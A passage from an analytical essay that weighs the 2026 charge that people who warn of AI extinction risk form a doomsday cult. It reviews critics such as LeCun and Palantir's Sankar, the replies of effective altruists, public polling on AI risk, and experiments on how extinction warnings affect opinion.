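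Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, made a similar charge from inside the field. He shared the 2018 Turing Award, computing's highest honour, with Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio for their work on neural networks. In June 2023, he dismissed the idea that AI threatens human existence (Kahn, 2023, *Meta's chief A.I. scientist calls A.I. doomers 'preposterous'*). He had also compared such fears to an "apocalyptic cult" by the time TIME interviewed him later that year (*Yann LeCun*).

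LeCun's reasons were mostly about engineering. He told the magazine that nobody had a design for a superintelligent system yet, and that engineers would make one safe as they had made jet airliners safe, through decades of testing and refinement. The editors added a note that thousands of passengers had died in that process. He also argued that the wish to dominate comes from the evolution of social species, and that a system can be intelligent without it. He admitted that working at Meta influenced his opinion to some extent. His belief at the time that large language models would soon hit a dead end now looks wrong, but he has not softened much. Fortune (2026) reported in May that he rejected apocalyptic warnings about jobs.

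LeCun used the word "cult" again in posts covered by The Decoder's *AI doomsayers are creating a cult of despair, two leading researchers warn*. The second researcher was François Chollet, then at Google, which he left in November 2024, so the posts must date from 2023 or 2024. LeCun was responding to screenshots from the chat server of PauseAI, a group that campaigns to halt AI development, in which members described months of grief and trouble sleeping and eating. He wrote that prophecies of doom make people give up, while a few radicals with rich and frightened donors gain influence over regulators. Chollet had heard from people who no longer saved for retirement, some because they expected AI to kill them within 20 years and others because they expected it to bring abundance. He therefore called "AI doomers" and "singularitarians" the same kind of cult.

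Chollet and LeCun mainly made a claim about harm, based on anecdotal evidence. People who receive a frightening diagnosis also lose sleep, whether or not the doctor is right. One person in the screenshots expressed a doubt one would not expect to hear in a cult, reminding the others that they had only expert opinions to go on and that experts are wrong all the time.

### Sankar and the Trump administration

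American conservatives took up the charge in earnest in September 2026, though some had attacked the same people earlier. In November 2025, Roytburg (2025) reported a claim by David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, that a "Doomer Industrial Complex" was at work. In July 2026, Pirate Wires (2026) accused effective altruism of treating a parent's preference for their own child as an evolutionary defect.

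Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, resigned from Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, and warned that AI companies were "gambling with our lives". Within days the heads of several AI companies called for slower development. Trump replied that the whole thing was a hoax. Scribner (2026) recounts in *This obscure philosophy has become Trump's new AI bogeyman* that the Defense Department posted "Americanism, not effective altruism" on X, and that Emil Michael, one of its under secretaries, told Fox News that the push for AI safety came from a "pretty dystopian" ideology.

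Shyam Sankar, the chief technology officer of the software company Palantir, was blunter on Fox News in mid-September. He called effective altruism "a religion, a cult-like belief, a doomsday cult" and said that its prophecies had no basis in technical reality. Townhall (2026), a conservative website, quoted him with approval. In an earlier interview, covered in La Razón's *Shyam Sankar, CTO de Palantir, dice que el pánico por la IA*, he said that secular people in Silicon Valley were filling the gap left by God with artificial general intelligence.

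He made two further accusations in September, both about power. In an essay summarised by The Free Press Journal's *'Attempted Coup'*, he accused effective altruists of trying to take control of AI away from ordinary Americans. In a post on X, quoted in ABC Color's *Qué es el altruismo eficaz, su nexo con la IA* (2026), he compared them to Marxist-Leninists. He wrote that both groups claim special knowledge of where history is going and conclude that an enlightened few must restrain everyone else for their own good.

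As evidence, Sankar said in an October television interview (CBS News, *Transcript*, 2026) that America has only about 2,000 AI researchers and that the vast majority share the effective altruist worldview. He cited no source for this, and the German site finanzen.net noted in *Palantir-Aktie bleibt volatil* that nobody has independently confirmed it. He also said that many AI researchers had taken up smoking to show one another how sure they were that AI would cure cancer, but named none.

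His other evidence was a list of failed predictions. He said the "doomsdayers" had thought an early OpenAI model too dangerous to release and had expected mass unemployment by now. He seems to have meant GPT-2, which OpenAI did hold back for some months in 2019. But the company was worried that people would use it to mass-produce fake news, not that it would end the world.

Sankar has better evidence for his claim that effective altruism has influenced the AI companies. Scribner writes that an organisation linked to the movement reportedly gave OpenAI $30 million in 2017, and that many of Anthropic's early staff and funders had ties to the movement. Sankar is also right that Yudkowsky's warnings go back to the early 2000s. A viewer who hears a researcher put the chance of extinction at 10 per cent may reasonably want to know about these connections. But it does not follow that the warning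 is "theological" and not scientific, which is what Sankar wants the viewer to conclude. People who warned about AI before today's systems existed may have been guessing, or they may have foreseen a real danger.

Sankar's employer, Palantir, would probably lose business if AI development slowed. It helps customers use other companies' models rather than building its own, and according to Fox Business' *America needs AI manufacturing speed to prevent global conflict and outpace adversaries*, it works with the US Army, Navy, Air Force and Space Force. Sankar does accept some regulation. He wants existing agencies to police the uses of AI, and he thinks AI companies should be liable for defective products.

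A week after his Fox News appearance, a memo by an outside political adviser to Trump was circulating in the White House, according to Curi and Caputo (2026) in *Scoop*. The adviser complained about effective altruism's values and connections, portraying it as a cultish fringe that puts foreigners before citizens and shrimp before families. Some effective altruists do worry about the suffering of shrimp. The adviser also named Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, as one of the people who built the movement's network.

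Conservative media used similar language. The New York Post called effective altruism a "wacky cult", and the Daily Caller used the phrase "The AI Doomsday Cartel". In The Blaze, the software engineer Charles Wilcox (2026) offered some evidence about conduct, citing a first-person account from Berkeley of groupthink, alleged sexual harassment and "cult-like communal living". But he used this account of a few social circles to argue that Congress should reject Anthropic's AI policy proposals, which have little to do with how people in those circles live.

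The administration attacked the movement partly because officials feared that slower development would let China catch up and might bring down a stock market that AI shares had lifted. Trump's allies also saw Amodei as an easy target before the midterm elections. Forlini (2026), in *How 'Effective Altruism' went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain*, interprets the campaign as an attempt to discredit wider public anxiety about AI before it led to legislation. Some Democrats also criticized the movement. One Democratic donor, who had invested in an AI company, told Curi and Caputo that effective altruists' beliefs are "crazy" and dangerous.

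### Critics of the industry

The charge also comes from people who distrust the AI companies. Émile Torres (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO and Why You Don't Hate Effective Altruism Enough*, calls effective altruism "a dangerous cult" and worries that Anthropic's stock market listing will bring it billions of dollars. Torres, who co-wrote the TESCREAL thesis, begins with Sam Bankman-Fried, the cryptocurrency entrepreneur who met William MacAskill for lunch in 2012, became the movement's most famous donor and went to prison for fraud. Sankar also cites him. Bankman-Fried's crimes may reflect badly on the judgement of people who promoted him, but they do not show that other effective altruists live under anyone's control. Torres has a modest interest in the argument, as a former longtermist who now writes about these movements for paying subscribers.

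The New Republic's *The Sudden Return of Effective Altruism* makes a milder criticism from the left. It argues that the movement's ideas give very rich people a moral excuse for seeking more wealth and power, but concedes that many effective altruists fund worthy projects.

In *The AI Con* (2025), the linguist Emily Bender and the sociologist Alex Hanna argue that AI enthusiasts ("boosters") and people alarmed by AI ("doomers") both exaggerate what the technology can do and so draw attention away from the harm it does now. Bender told Prospect after Coxon's resignation that she disliked "how expertise is being constructed" in the news. The magazine added that insiders of both kinds are believed too readily, while critics are pigeonholed as sceptics. Bender is one of those critics, so she has some stake in who counts as an expert. Her argument that both groups hold false beliefs about AI does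 not depend on calling either one a cult.

The political scientist Henry Farrell uses the word "cult" for both sides of what he calls a religious schism among AI engineers. In The Economist's *The Singularity is Nigh!*, he describes one sect that worships progress and another that is terrified of godlike forces. He traces both to science fiction, particularly Vernor Vinge's. He also recalls an older "religion of the engineers", whose founder wanted a 21-member "Council of Newton" to direct human progress. Farrell mainly complains that the quarrel has crowded out practical questions about AI.

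Other critics target the people who hope to build a superintelligence. A writer for Religion News Service objects that technology executives are preaching an oversimplified kind of salvation. Connor Leahy, who campaigns against superintelligence, argues in an interview summarised by CEOInterviews that a culture rooted in transhumanism, Extropianism and effective altruism is driving the race to build AI. Sankar thinks the fear of superintelligence is baseless, but he also blames effective altruists for the state of AI, and told Fox News that they are obsessed with creating a "machine god".

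### How the accused reply

Effective altruists answer that their movement is too loose to be a cult. It has no leader, and people at its October conference in New York told AFP that it should not be seen as a single bloc. Zachary Robinson, who runs the Centre for Effective Altruism, said in Khaleej Times' *Under fire over AI, effective altruism wants to tell its own story* (2026) that global health and development had for many years received much more of the movement's money than AI had. An effective altruist who spoke to Roytburg laughed off the charge: "I'd like to see the cult that's dedicated to doing altruism effectively." These replies are fair when the charge is against the movement as a whole.

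Dario Amodei, who leads Anthropic, has said in interviews that he is not a member of the effective altruism movement, and his sister Daniela, the company's president, does not identify as an effective altruist. She is, however, married to Holden Karnofsky, a prominent figure in the movement who works at Anthropic.

The cult charge is hardest to apply to Geoffrey Hinton, who came to the subject through decades of work on neural networks, not through effective altruism or LessWrong. He won a Nobel Prize for that work and resigned from Google in 2023 to talk more freely about AI's dangers. In September 2026 an interviewer on the BBC's Newsnight asked him about an Anthropic researcher's estimate that AI had a more than 10 per cent chance of wiping out humanity within a decade. Hinton called the estimate "not unreasonable". Yoshua Bengio, whose background is similar, has also warned of catastrophe.

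When TIME asked LeCun about the views of his old colleague Hinton, LeCun said that Hinton rates the intelligence of language models more highly than he does, and so expects them to lead to human-level AI more easily. He did not attribute Hinton's views to a cult. This is an ordinary scientific disagreement, and one of them can be wrong without belonging to a cult. Andreessen accounts for people like Hinton by saying that the cult has "pulled in" some real experts. His claim is hard to test, because any expert who comes to agree with the warnings counts as another recruit.

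Politicians with little else in common were also alarmed. After Coxon's resignation, Axios' *Behind the Curtain* reported that the Republican senator Ted Cruz had called the risks "dangerous and frightening", while Bernie Sanders was arranging a briefing for senators. Critics could reply that both men were repeating ideas that rationalists and effective altruists had spread. That may well be true, but it only tells us where the ideas came from. Nadav Brandes, a geneticist at the New York conference, gave the movement credit for spreading them, saying that without those pioneers nobody would take the issue very seriously today.

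### Is talk of doom marketing?

Many critics think AI companies talk about catastrophe because it is good for business. Mark O'Connell, who wrote a book about transhumanists, writes in The Irish Times that if a product is powerful enough to wipe out humanity, investors will assume it is powerful enough to make them very rich. For the same reason, Sankar has called pessimism a fundraising strategy. In PBS's *Doom Trolling* (2026), the computer scientist Cal Newport calls such talk "doom trolling" and wants the industry to stop.

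At least one company has clearly used fear of AI to sell a product. The Religion News Service writer describes a Super Bowl commercial in which the actor Chris Hemsworth imagines Amazon's Alexa+ assistant killing him in several ways, before viewers learn that the commercial is for Alexa+. It is less clear whether serious warnings about AI are also marketing.

The history of the warnings counts against the claim that they are marketing. More than a decade ago, O'Connell himself spent months listening to people who feared AI. They had no chatbot to sell, and by his own account the technology was still an abstract notion. Some of the people who give the warnings now are giving up money or asking governments to shut the business down. Hinton and Coxon left their jobs, and Yudkowsky's institute wants development to stop.

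Coxon's critics still suspect his motives. The Daily Wire suggested that he was already thinking of quitting when he joined Anthropic, where he worked for only about four months. Wilcox points to reports that a communications firm was seeking interviews for him the day after he resigned, and that the firm has also worked with well-known "doomers". If so, his warning had professional publicity behind it, but it was strange publicity for an AI company, since he was telling the public not to trust two of them.

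The effects on business are mixed. Axios described the AI companies as "in full panic" about public hostility even before Coxon spoke out, and members of Congress responded to him by calling for new regulation. If the companies meant to win over the public, they did it badly. Investors were less worried, and by Wilcox's account Anthropic went public a few weeks later at a valuation of roughly $1.5 trillion. Warnings of doom may therefore impress investors while frightening voters. But the people who give these warnings may also believe them. Axios points out that employees see new models weeks before the public does, and early data on future ones months in advance.

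Wilcox and Andreessen argue instead that companies use fear to obtain regulations that keep out competitors. Wilcox's best evidence is that Anthropic has lobbied for limits on exports of advanced chips, and he argues that the company benefits from suspicion of open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. But O'Connell says that Silicon Valley has lobbied relentlessly against regulation and means self-regulation when it talks about "guardrails". Both accounts could be right about different companies, but then no single commercial strategy explains why the industry warns about AI.

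The marketing theory is also in tension with the cult charge, because cult members believe what they preach and marketers may not. Sankar has made both accusations. Andreessen reconciles them with a comparison to Prohibition in the 1920s, when Baptists sincerely wanted to ban alcohol and bootleggers got rich from the ban. He thinks AI also has sincere believers and profiteers, which is plausible. But a financial motive doesn't show whether a warning is true, and people who offer reassurance can have one too. Palantir, the chipmaker Nvidia and Andreessen's own firm all stand to gain if nobody slows AI down.

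## What does the public believe about AI risk?

Most American adults say they worry that AI could threaten human survival, a concern they share with the people whom Sankar and Andreessen call a cult. But far fewer expect AI to wipe out humanity, and hardly any rank AI among their most important issues.

### The polls of September 2026

Quinnipiac University's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published on 30 September, found that 38 per cent of adults were very concerned and 35 per cent somewhat concerned that future AI systems could threaten human survival. Another 14 per cent were not so concerned and 11 per cent not concerned at all. The pollsters interviewed 1,202 people between 24 and 27 September, according to Al-Ahed News' *Poll Finds Most Americans Concerned About AI’s Potential Threat to Humanity*.

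Public First, a London polling firm, asked 2,064 American adults online for Politico between 13 and 15 September how large the risk was that advanced AI would destroy humanity. Seventeen per cent said it was almost certain, 20 per cent saw a significant risk and 26 per cent a moderate one, according to The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026). A further 15 per cent thought the risk very small and 7 per cent saw none, according to Interia's *Rośnie strach przed sztuczną inteligencją*, a Polish report. Most headlines used the total of 63 per cent, which falls to 37 per cent without the people who answered "moderate". It is doubtful that respondents used that word as strictly as they would for the risk of their plane crashing.

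Other pollsters asked about harm more generally. In a CBS News/YouGov survey of 2,051 adults from 16 to 18 September, most worried that AI models would act on their own to harm people (CBS News, *Will AI harm humans?*, 2026). In a Reuters/Ipsos poll of 1,277 adults that ended on 20 September, 73 per cent worried that AI companies had not gone far enough to prevent serious harm to society (The Straits Times, *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough*). The AP-NORC polling centre interviewed 2,140 adults between 24 and 28 September. Sixty-four per cent said AI was developing too quickly, and eight in ten wanted the government to treat keeping it under human control as a high priority (Labow, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*, 2026).

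All of these polls came within weeks of Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic, and 69 per cent of the Reuters/Ipsos respondents had followed the news that AI companies were calling for a slowdown. Some evidence suggests that the worry they recorded was not just a brief reaction to these events. Quinnipiac found that 53 per cent of Americans expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives, compared with 55 per cent in March. The share who told Reuters/Ipsos that AI was having a negative impact on society rose only from 36 per cent in August to 39 per cent. These questions are about AI's effects in general, so fear of extinction could still have jumped in September. But a majority already thought AI might one day destroy humanity in a Yahoo/YouGov survey of October 2025, reported by Android Central.

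### Why the numbers differ

YouGov has asked Americans since 2023 how concerned they are about "the possibility that AI will cause the end of the human race on Earth". The question does not separate people who think this is likely from people who are concerned only because it would be terrible. Parents, for example, worry about kidnapping even when they know it is very rare.

Two surveys from April 2023 suggest that more people worry about AI ending the human race than think it likely. YouGov (2023) found that 46 per cent of 20,810 adults were very or somewhat concerned about it. Rethink Priorities, a research organisation with ties to effective altruism, asked 2,444 adults how likely they thought it was. It estimated that 9 per cent of Americans considered extinction from AI at least moderately likely within ten years, and 22 per cent within fifty.

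More people call human extinction from AI likely when the question sets no deadline. In another 2023 YouGov survey, 44 per cent rated AI a likely cause of human extinction, well behind nuclear weapons (70 per cent), world war (67 per cent) and an act of God (62 per cent). If respondents took "act of God" literally, more Americans considered God a likely cause of extinction than AI.

The best recent figures on what people expect from AI come from a survey of 3,008 registered voters by the magazine The Argument, conducted between 29 May and 3 June 2026. About a quarter thought it likely that AI would cause human extinction, but only 6 per cent put AI among their top two issues, so most of the people who call extinction likely do not treat it as an emergency. They may have meant the distant future, or given a quick answer to a question they had never considered. Either way, pollsters will find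 more fear when they ask about a named danger than when they ask people what is on their minds. The survey came before the September warnings, and Kobe Yank-Jacobs, a contributor to the magazine, worried that it would take a crisis to make voters care more.

The answer options also affect the results. When Politico asked respondents to choose between pausing and continuing the development of more advanced AI, 48 per cent preferred a pause and 31 per cent preferred to continue. Quinnipiac offered four options, and 30 per cent wanted companies to stop developing powerful systems until someone could evaluate their safety, while 47 per cent wanted them to slow down. Some of Politico's support for a pause probably came from people who would have chosen a slowdown if it had been an option.

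Ipsos got two very different results within about a month. In its October poll for ABC News and The Washington Post, 57 per cent of Americans said AI was bad for society and 42 per cent said it was good, according to Political Wire's *Most Americans Say AI Is Bad for Society* (2026). Both figures were lower in its September poll for Reuters, at 39 and 11 per cent, because half of the respondents were unsure or did not answer. Many people evidently have no firm opinion and pick a side only if pressed. When Gallup asked in 2025 whether AI was just the next new technology or a novel kind of threat, the public split almost evenly.

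Americans also worry more about people misusing AI than about AI acting on its own. In a Quinnipiac poll, 52 per cent were more concerned about humans using AI to harm humanity, and 33 per cent about autonomous AI agents doing so. CBS News found the same order. This complicates any comparison with Yudkowsky, whose central fear is a superintelligence that nobody controls. Someone who worries that terrorists will use a chatbot to design a virus can believe that AI threatens human survival without having any opinion about superintelligence.

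### Liberals and conservatives

In 2023, similar shares of liberals (42 per cent) and conservatives (45 per cent) were worried that AI would end humanity. By September 2026, the figures were 61 per cent for liberals and 44 per cent for conservatives, according to YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*.

Worry among the public as a whole did not rise steadily over those years. When YouGov repeated its question in November 2023, the total had fallen from 46 to 43 per cent. MarketingProfs' *How Concerned Are Americans About AI?* describes a survey from late 2024 in which the total was 36 per cent, but 49 per cent among people who said they knew a great deal about AI. When YouGov asked in March 2026 about the danger that any technology would end the human race, 41 per cent were concerned.

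Liberals also became more worried about AI in general. Pew Research Center's *Democrats are now more worried than Republicans about AI* (2026) reports that 63 per cent of liberal Democrats in June were more concerned than excited about AI in daily life, up from 45 per cent in 2023. YouGov measured almost exactly the same rise for extinction. Among conservative Republicans, the share who were more concerned fell by 14 points. This is probably partly because President Trump has championed fast AI development, so opinions about AI have begun to follow opinions about him. If so, many liberals who now tell pollsters they fear extinction are expressing a general dislike of AI, and few of them have been persuaded by an argument about superintelligence.

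The partisan gap depends heavily on the question. In an Economist/YouGov poll of 18 to 21 September, 53 per cent of Democrats and 29 per cent of Republicans called the risks of AI very serious, according to YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026). The gap was much smaller in Politico's poll, where 70 per cent of Kamala Harris's voters and 60 per cent of Trump's saw at least a moderate risk that AI would destroy humanity. According to The Blaze's *Poll* (2026), 17 per cent on both the left and the right thought this almost certain.

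In one poll, the gap is reversed. Fox News' *Voters expect AI to transform our lives* reports on interviews with 1,004 registered voters around the beginning of March 2026. Overall, 52 per cent were extremely or very concerned that AI would eventually take control of humans, compared with 63 per cent of very conservative voters. Fear of losing control is different from fear of extinction, and some conservatives may have been thinking of the people who run technology companies.

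Conservatives also worried more in May 2023, soon after the first warnings reached Washington. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll reported by BusinessWorld, 70 per cent of Trump's voters and 60 per cent of Joe Biden's agreed that AI could threaten humankind. Evangelical Christians were more likely than others to agree strongly. A Clearer Thinking study of 16 worries about AI found that political views made no significant difference to overall concern. Being a woman and being spiritual each weakly predicted greater concern, and all the demographic traits together explained just 8 per cent of the variation in concern.

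These findings fit poorly with the idea that fear of AI takes the place of lost religious faith, since religious people seem at least as afraid as anyone else. But Sankar made that claim about secular people in Silicon Valley, and a national poll provides very little evidence about them.

### Jobs and trust

More people expect AI to reduce the number of jobs than expect it to cause human extinction. In Pew's June survey, 71 per cent of Americans thought AI would lead to fewer jobs over the next 20 years, up from 64 per cent in 2024. Quinnipiac University (2026) found that the share expecting fewer job opportunities rose from 56 per cent in April 2025 to 70 per cent in March 2026. Because these figures measure what people expect, they are best compared with the quarter of voters who call extinction likely, not the 73 per cent who are concerned about it.

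People worry less about their own jobs. In the late-2024 survey, 72 per cent were not concerned about losing their job or some of their hours to AI. GovAI's *What does the public think about AI*, a review of surveys from several countries, also found that people generally expected AI to increase unemployment, but most in North America and Europe did not expect it to replace them in the next few years.

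The two fears often go together. Ron Theusch, a truck driver in rural Minnesota who took part in the AP-NORC poll, named jobs as his main concern and pictured self-driving trucks on the interstate day and night. He then brought up "Terminator", the film in which robots try to exterminate humanity, and said people relate to it (Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026)). CBS News found that people who expect AI to take jobs are also more pessimistic about AI in other ways.

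Few Americans trust the leaders of AI companies. In a Quinnipiac poll, 45 per cent said they had no trust at all in them, 29 per cent said "not so much", and only 3 per cent said they had a lot. Yet about half of Politico's respondents thought that AI leaders who warn of human extinction genuinely believe it, while 26 per cent thought the warnings were marketing, a view popular with critics of the industry. The two results are compatible, because a person may believe that an executive is frightened and still doubt that he will put safety before profit.

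This distrust makes regulation popular. Eighty-six per cent of Quinnipiac's respondents would require AI companies to meet independent safety standards even if that slowed development. The Future of Life Institute (2025), which campaigns against the race to build superintelligence, surveyed 2,000 adults in autumn 2025 and found that just under two-thirds favoured an immediate pause until developers could prove that advanced AI was safe. The institute has an interest in that result, but independent polls also found support for regulation. But CBS News found that very few people wanted to stop AI altogether, and that most wanted the United States to develop it faster than China.

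### Outside the United States

Opinion in other rich countries looks broadly similar. Politico's September polling covered 12,407 adults in six countries. 72news.ru's *Опрос Politico показал опасения американцев перед искусственным интеллектом*, a Russian report, gives 50.8 per cent for Britain, 50.2 for Canada, 48.3 for France, 47.7 for the United States and 45.1 for Germany. It describes these as the shares of people who see a risk in uncontrolled AI development, but the American figure matches the 48 per cent who wanted a pause. All five are therefore probably the shares who wanted a pause, which are weak evidence about fear of extinction. Spain was the least worried of the six, with 39.8 per cent in favour of carrying on.

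In an Opinium poll, almost one in four British adults said they had stopped using AI or were using it less because of warnings about its risks, according to LBC's *Nearly a quarter of Brits cool AI use after 'doomsday' warnings*. Among those aged 18 to 34, it was about a third. The great majority of these people had only cut down, and people are not very reliable judges of why their habits change. Of those polled, 37 per cent wanted a pause in developing the most powerful systems until there were stronger safeguards, and another 18 per cent wanted development to stop altogether.

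### Can a majority belong to a cult?

In the United States, about six in ten adults see at least a moderate risk that AI will destroy humanity. The belief that it might is therefore no longer unusual enough there to mark a group as a cult in the sociological sense. Most Trump voters also think AI could kill everyone, so that belief alone is not a reason to call effective altruists a doomsday cult.

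Even with these poll results, a particular group could still be a cult. The Peoples Temple preached racial equality, which most Americans now accept, and it was a cult by almost anyone's standards.

The polls show that some of the futurists' beliefs are now common, but not that the public has adopted their whole outlook. Most of the adults in the Future of Life Institute's survey expected someone to build superhuman AI, and Rethink Priorities estimated in 2023 that 67 per cent of Americans thought it at least moderately likely that AI would become more intelligent than people. But a person can believe that superhuman AI is coming and is dangerous without sharing longtermists' concern for the far future or wanting to upload a mind.

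Americans seem divided about transhumanist hopes, and many seem to have mixed feelings themselves. In the University of Wisconsin–Madison's *Public Attitudes on AI* (2026), 65.9 per cent agreed that using AI in science and technology would "allow humanity to push beyond its current limits", an idea much like Max More's. But 59.4 per cent agreed that it would cross boundaries that should not be crossed, so at least a quarter must have agreed with both statements. Some of those who agreed with the first may have been thinking only of better medicines.

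The belief also differs in intensity. Members of an apocalyptic movement tend to arrange their lives around the end of the world. The 17 per cent of Americans who call destruction by AI almost certain would number more than 40 million adults, but there is little sign that many of them have arranged their lives around that belief.

None of this makes the belief true. Talking Points Memo's *AI Isn’t Conscious But Are Its Feelings Getting Hurt?* remarked that majority opinion should not be treated as a guide to reality on this subject. That seems right, since most respondents know little about how AI systems work. Townhall's *AI Moral Panic Demands Leadership, Not Pandering* (2026) went further and compared the public's fear to the Salem witch trials. A panic that has reached most of the country is hard to reconcile with Sankar's "doomsday cult", unless a small cult started it. But people can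 come to fear AI without a cult's influence, as with a truck driver who thinks of "Terminator" when he hears about AI.

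## Does religious or cult language change what people think about AI risk?

Polls measure how many people fear AI, but not whether the way others talk about AI made them afraid. People who warn about AI talk of human extinction, which might frighten the public, distract it from other problems or even push someone to violence. Their opponents call them a cult, which might lead the public to dismiss them. Researchers have run experiments on warnings about AI, but the best-known studies of the word "cult" are older and concern religious groups.

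### Do warnings of extinction distract people from present harms?

Emily Bender, Alex Hanna and many other critics think that talk of catastrophe draws attention away from the harm AI does now. A 2023 editorial in Nature urged people to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday". *Big bang, low bar*, an essay on how the public debates risk, notes that The Washington Post published a similar piece a week later. The Post piece quoted critics who thought the warnings "sound closer to a religion than research" and complained that the people behind them were obsessed with a single catastrophe.

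In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025), University of Zurich political scientists Hoes and Gilardi tested whether this distraction happens. They ran three online experiments in 2024 with 10,800 people. The February and June experiments were in the United States, and half of the participants in the May experiment were British.

One group read five headlines, each with a few opening lines, about AI as a threat to humanity's existence. Another group read about present harms such as bias and misinformation, a third read about AI's benefits, and a control group read nothing. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of The New York Times so they would sound alike. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various harms, how likely those harms were within ten years, and how large their impact would be.

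The table compares people who read the existential headlines with the control group. The last column gives the probability that a difference this large would arise by chance if the headlines had no effect. This probability is adjusted because Hoes and Gilardi tested many predictions at once, and researchers usually want it to be below 0.05.

| What participants rated | Experiment | Scale | Change in points | Adjusted probability |
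|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm | February | 1–5 | +0.28 | below 0.01 |
| | June | 1–5 | +0.25 | 0.01 |
| | June | 1–10 | +0.31 | 0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause present harms | February | 1–5 | +0.18 | below 0.01 |
| | June | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| | June | 1–10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood of present harms | May | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| | June | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
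| Impact of present harms | May | 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| | June | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

Reading about extinction made people rate AI as slightly more capable of causing it, by about a quarter of a point on the five-point scale. Concern about present harms mostly stayed the same, and in February it rose slightly. Only the May experiment gives the critics any support, because readers of the existential headlines rated the impact of present harms 0.42 points lower. That result narrowly missed statistical significance, and the larger June experiment did not reproduce it. In June, every group also rated AI as more capable of causing present harms than existential ones, and more likely to do so.

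This is good evidence against the idea that a frightening headline makes readers worry less about other dangers, but weaker evidence about newspapers and governments. Survey respondents can rate every danger as serious, but newspapers have limited space and parliaments have limited time. Talk of extinction could crowd out other subjects there even if readers remained just as worried about them. In the University of Zurich press release *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, Hoes is more cautious than the paper's title, saying only that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of present ones.

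The experiments also varied the subject of the headlines but not their tone. No group read about the same danger in calmer or more biblical words, so the results don't show whether apocalyptic language has an effect beyond that of the bad news itself.

### Do warnings persuade people, or move them to act?

A longer and more personal warning seems to have a larger effect on some listeners. Nate Soares, the president of Yudkowsky's institute and his co-author on *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, spoke about the book at Harvard in March 2026. He talked for about 13 minutes. Greg Kestin, who teaches physics there, then questioned him for 35 minutes, both raising counterarguments and drawing out his case, and the audience asked questions at the end. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) compares the answers that 89 audience members gave before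 and after the event.

Participants estimated the probability that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of power, assuming that companies could develop it largely unimpeded. The average estimate rose from 50.5 to 56.9 per cent. Most people, 61 per cent, chose the same range as before, while 29 people chose a higher range and six chose a lower one. Newcomers to the subject changed their answers most: of the 15 people who had heard only a little about it, nine raised their estimates and none lowered them. None of the ten self-described experts raised their estimates and two lowered them, though these numbers are too small to show much.

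Newcomers might change their views most because they are hearing the arguments for the first time, or because a confident speaker sways them easily. The survey cannot show which explanation is right. It had no control group, the speaker was one of its two authors, and people who had just listened to him may have felt some pressure to agree, even in anonymous answers. The audience was also unusual, since its average estimate before Soares spoke was about three times the average that AI researchers gave to a similar question in 2023.

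A message that changes people's estimates may not get them to act. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) asked 1,063 Americans in October 2025 which messages about AI would make them most likely to act, for example by signing a petition or contacting a representative. They wrote three messages on each of six themes: jobs, children, weapons of mass destruction, inequality, mental health and existential risk. In each of 15 rounds, respondents saw four randomly chosen messages and picked the most and least compelling.

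Messages about jobs did best, followed by messages about children. Messages about existential risk came last overall and were worst or second-worst in most demographic groups, though they came fourth among people aged 18 to 24. Trippenbach and colleagues conclude that existential risk is not an effective theme for engaging the public.

That is a stronger conclusion than the test supports. The method ranks messages against one another, so the theme in last place might still persuade many people if they heard nothing else. Three messages are also a small sample of what someone could say about extinction. One badly received line, about an AI therapist that made its user doubt what was real, lowered the score of the whole mental health theme. The test also recorded only what respondents said would move them. In focus groups, people cared deeply about jobs but rarely connected the danger with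 politics, and often thought it was up to them to retrain. So the theme that won the test may produce less action than its score suggests.

Trippenbach and colleagues argue that extinction messages are weak because people avoid reminders of death, underestimate exponential growth, and find it hard to engage with a danger unlike anything in their own lives. They admit that they have no direct experimental evidence that these general psychological mechanisms apply to AI. They also discuss a counterexample, *The Day After*, a 1983 film about nuclear war that did affect public opinion. They answer that many people in 1983 still remembered the bombed cities of the Second World War.

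The authors are campaigners as well as researchers. They work for the Seismic Foundation, the Centre for Future Generations and the agency Blue State, and they want public pressure to produce stricter regulation of AI. An earlier Seismic survey had identified jobs and relationships as promising themes, so the test confirmed a strategy that Seismic already favoured. But the authors also say that early warnings of mortal danger moved them to act. They had no obvious wish to find that such warnings fail to move most other people, which makes the result a little more credible.

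The September 2026 polls do not contradict the study by Trippenbach and colleagues. Most Americans were worried about AI and human survival, but concern was already high when the researchers ran their test. They argued that this worry does not turn into political demands, and as late as June 2026 few voters ranked AI among their top issues.

The events of that September fit less well. Within days, Jacob Coxon's warning about catastrophe got a political response that years of earlier warnings had not. The response came mainly from powerful people, though, and the polls did not measure whether ordinary voters had signed or joined anything. Coxon's warning also came with a story about a young man who had given up his job, which is easier to picture than an abstract statement about extinction. That would be consistent with the paper's advice to make the danger concrete.

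### What the word "cult" does

A group's label probably affects how people judge it. In *The Psychological Framing of Cults* (1992), Jeffery Pfeifer asked people to read about a young man who joins a group and goes through its indoctrination. Some read that the group was the Moonies (members of the Unification Church), while others read that it was the Marines or the Catholic Church. The descriptions were otherwise identical, but the name significantly affected how readers rated the group's methods and the young man. The readers had learned most of what they knew about cults secondhand.

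Pfeifer changed the name of the group, however, and a name has associations beyond the word "cult". A reader may find the same drill less worrying in the Marines than in a private sect because the Marines answer to an elected government. Some of the difference could therefore come from sensible background knowledge rather than prejudice.

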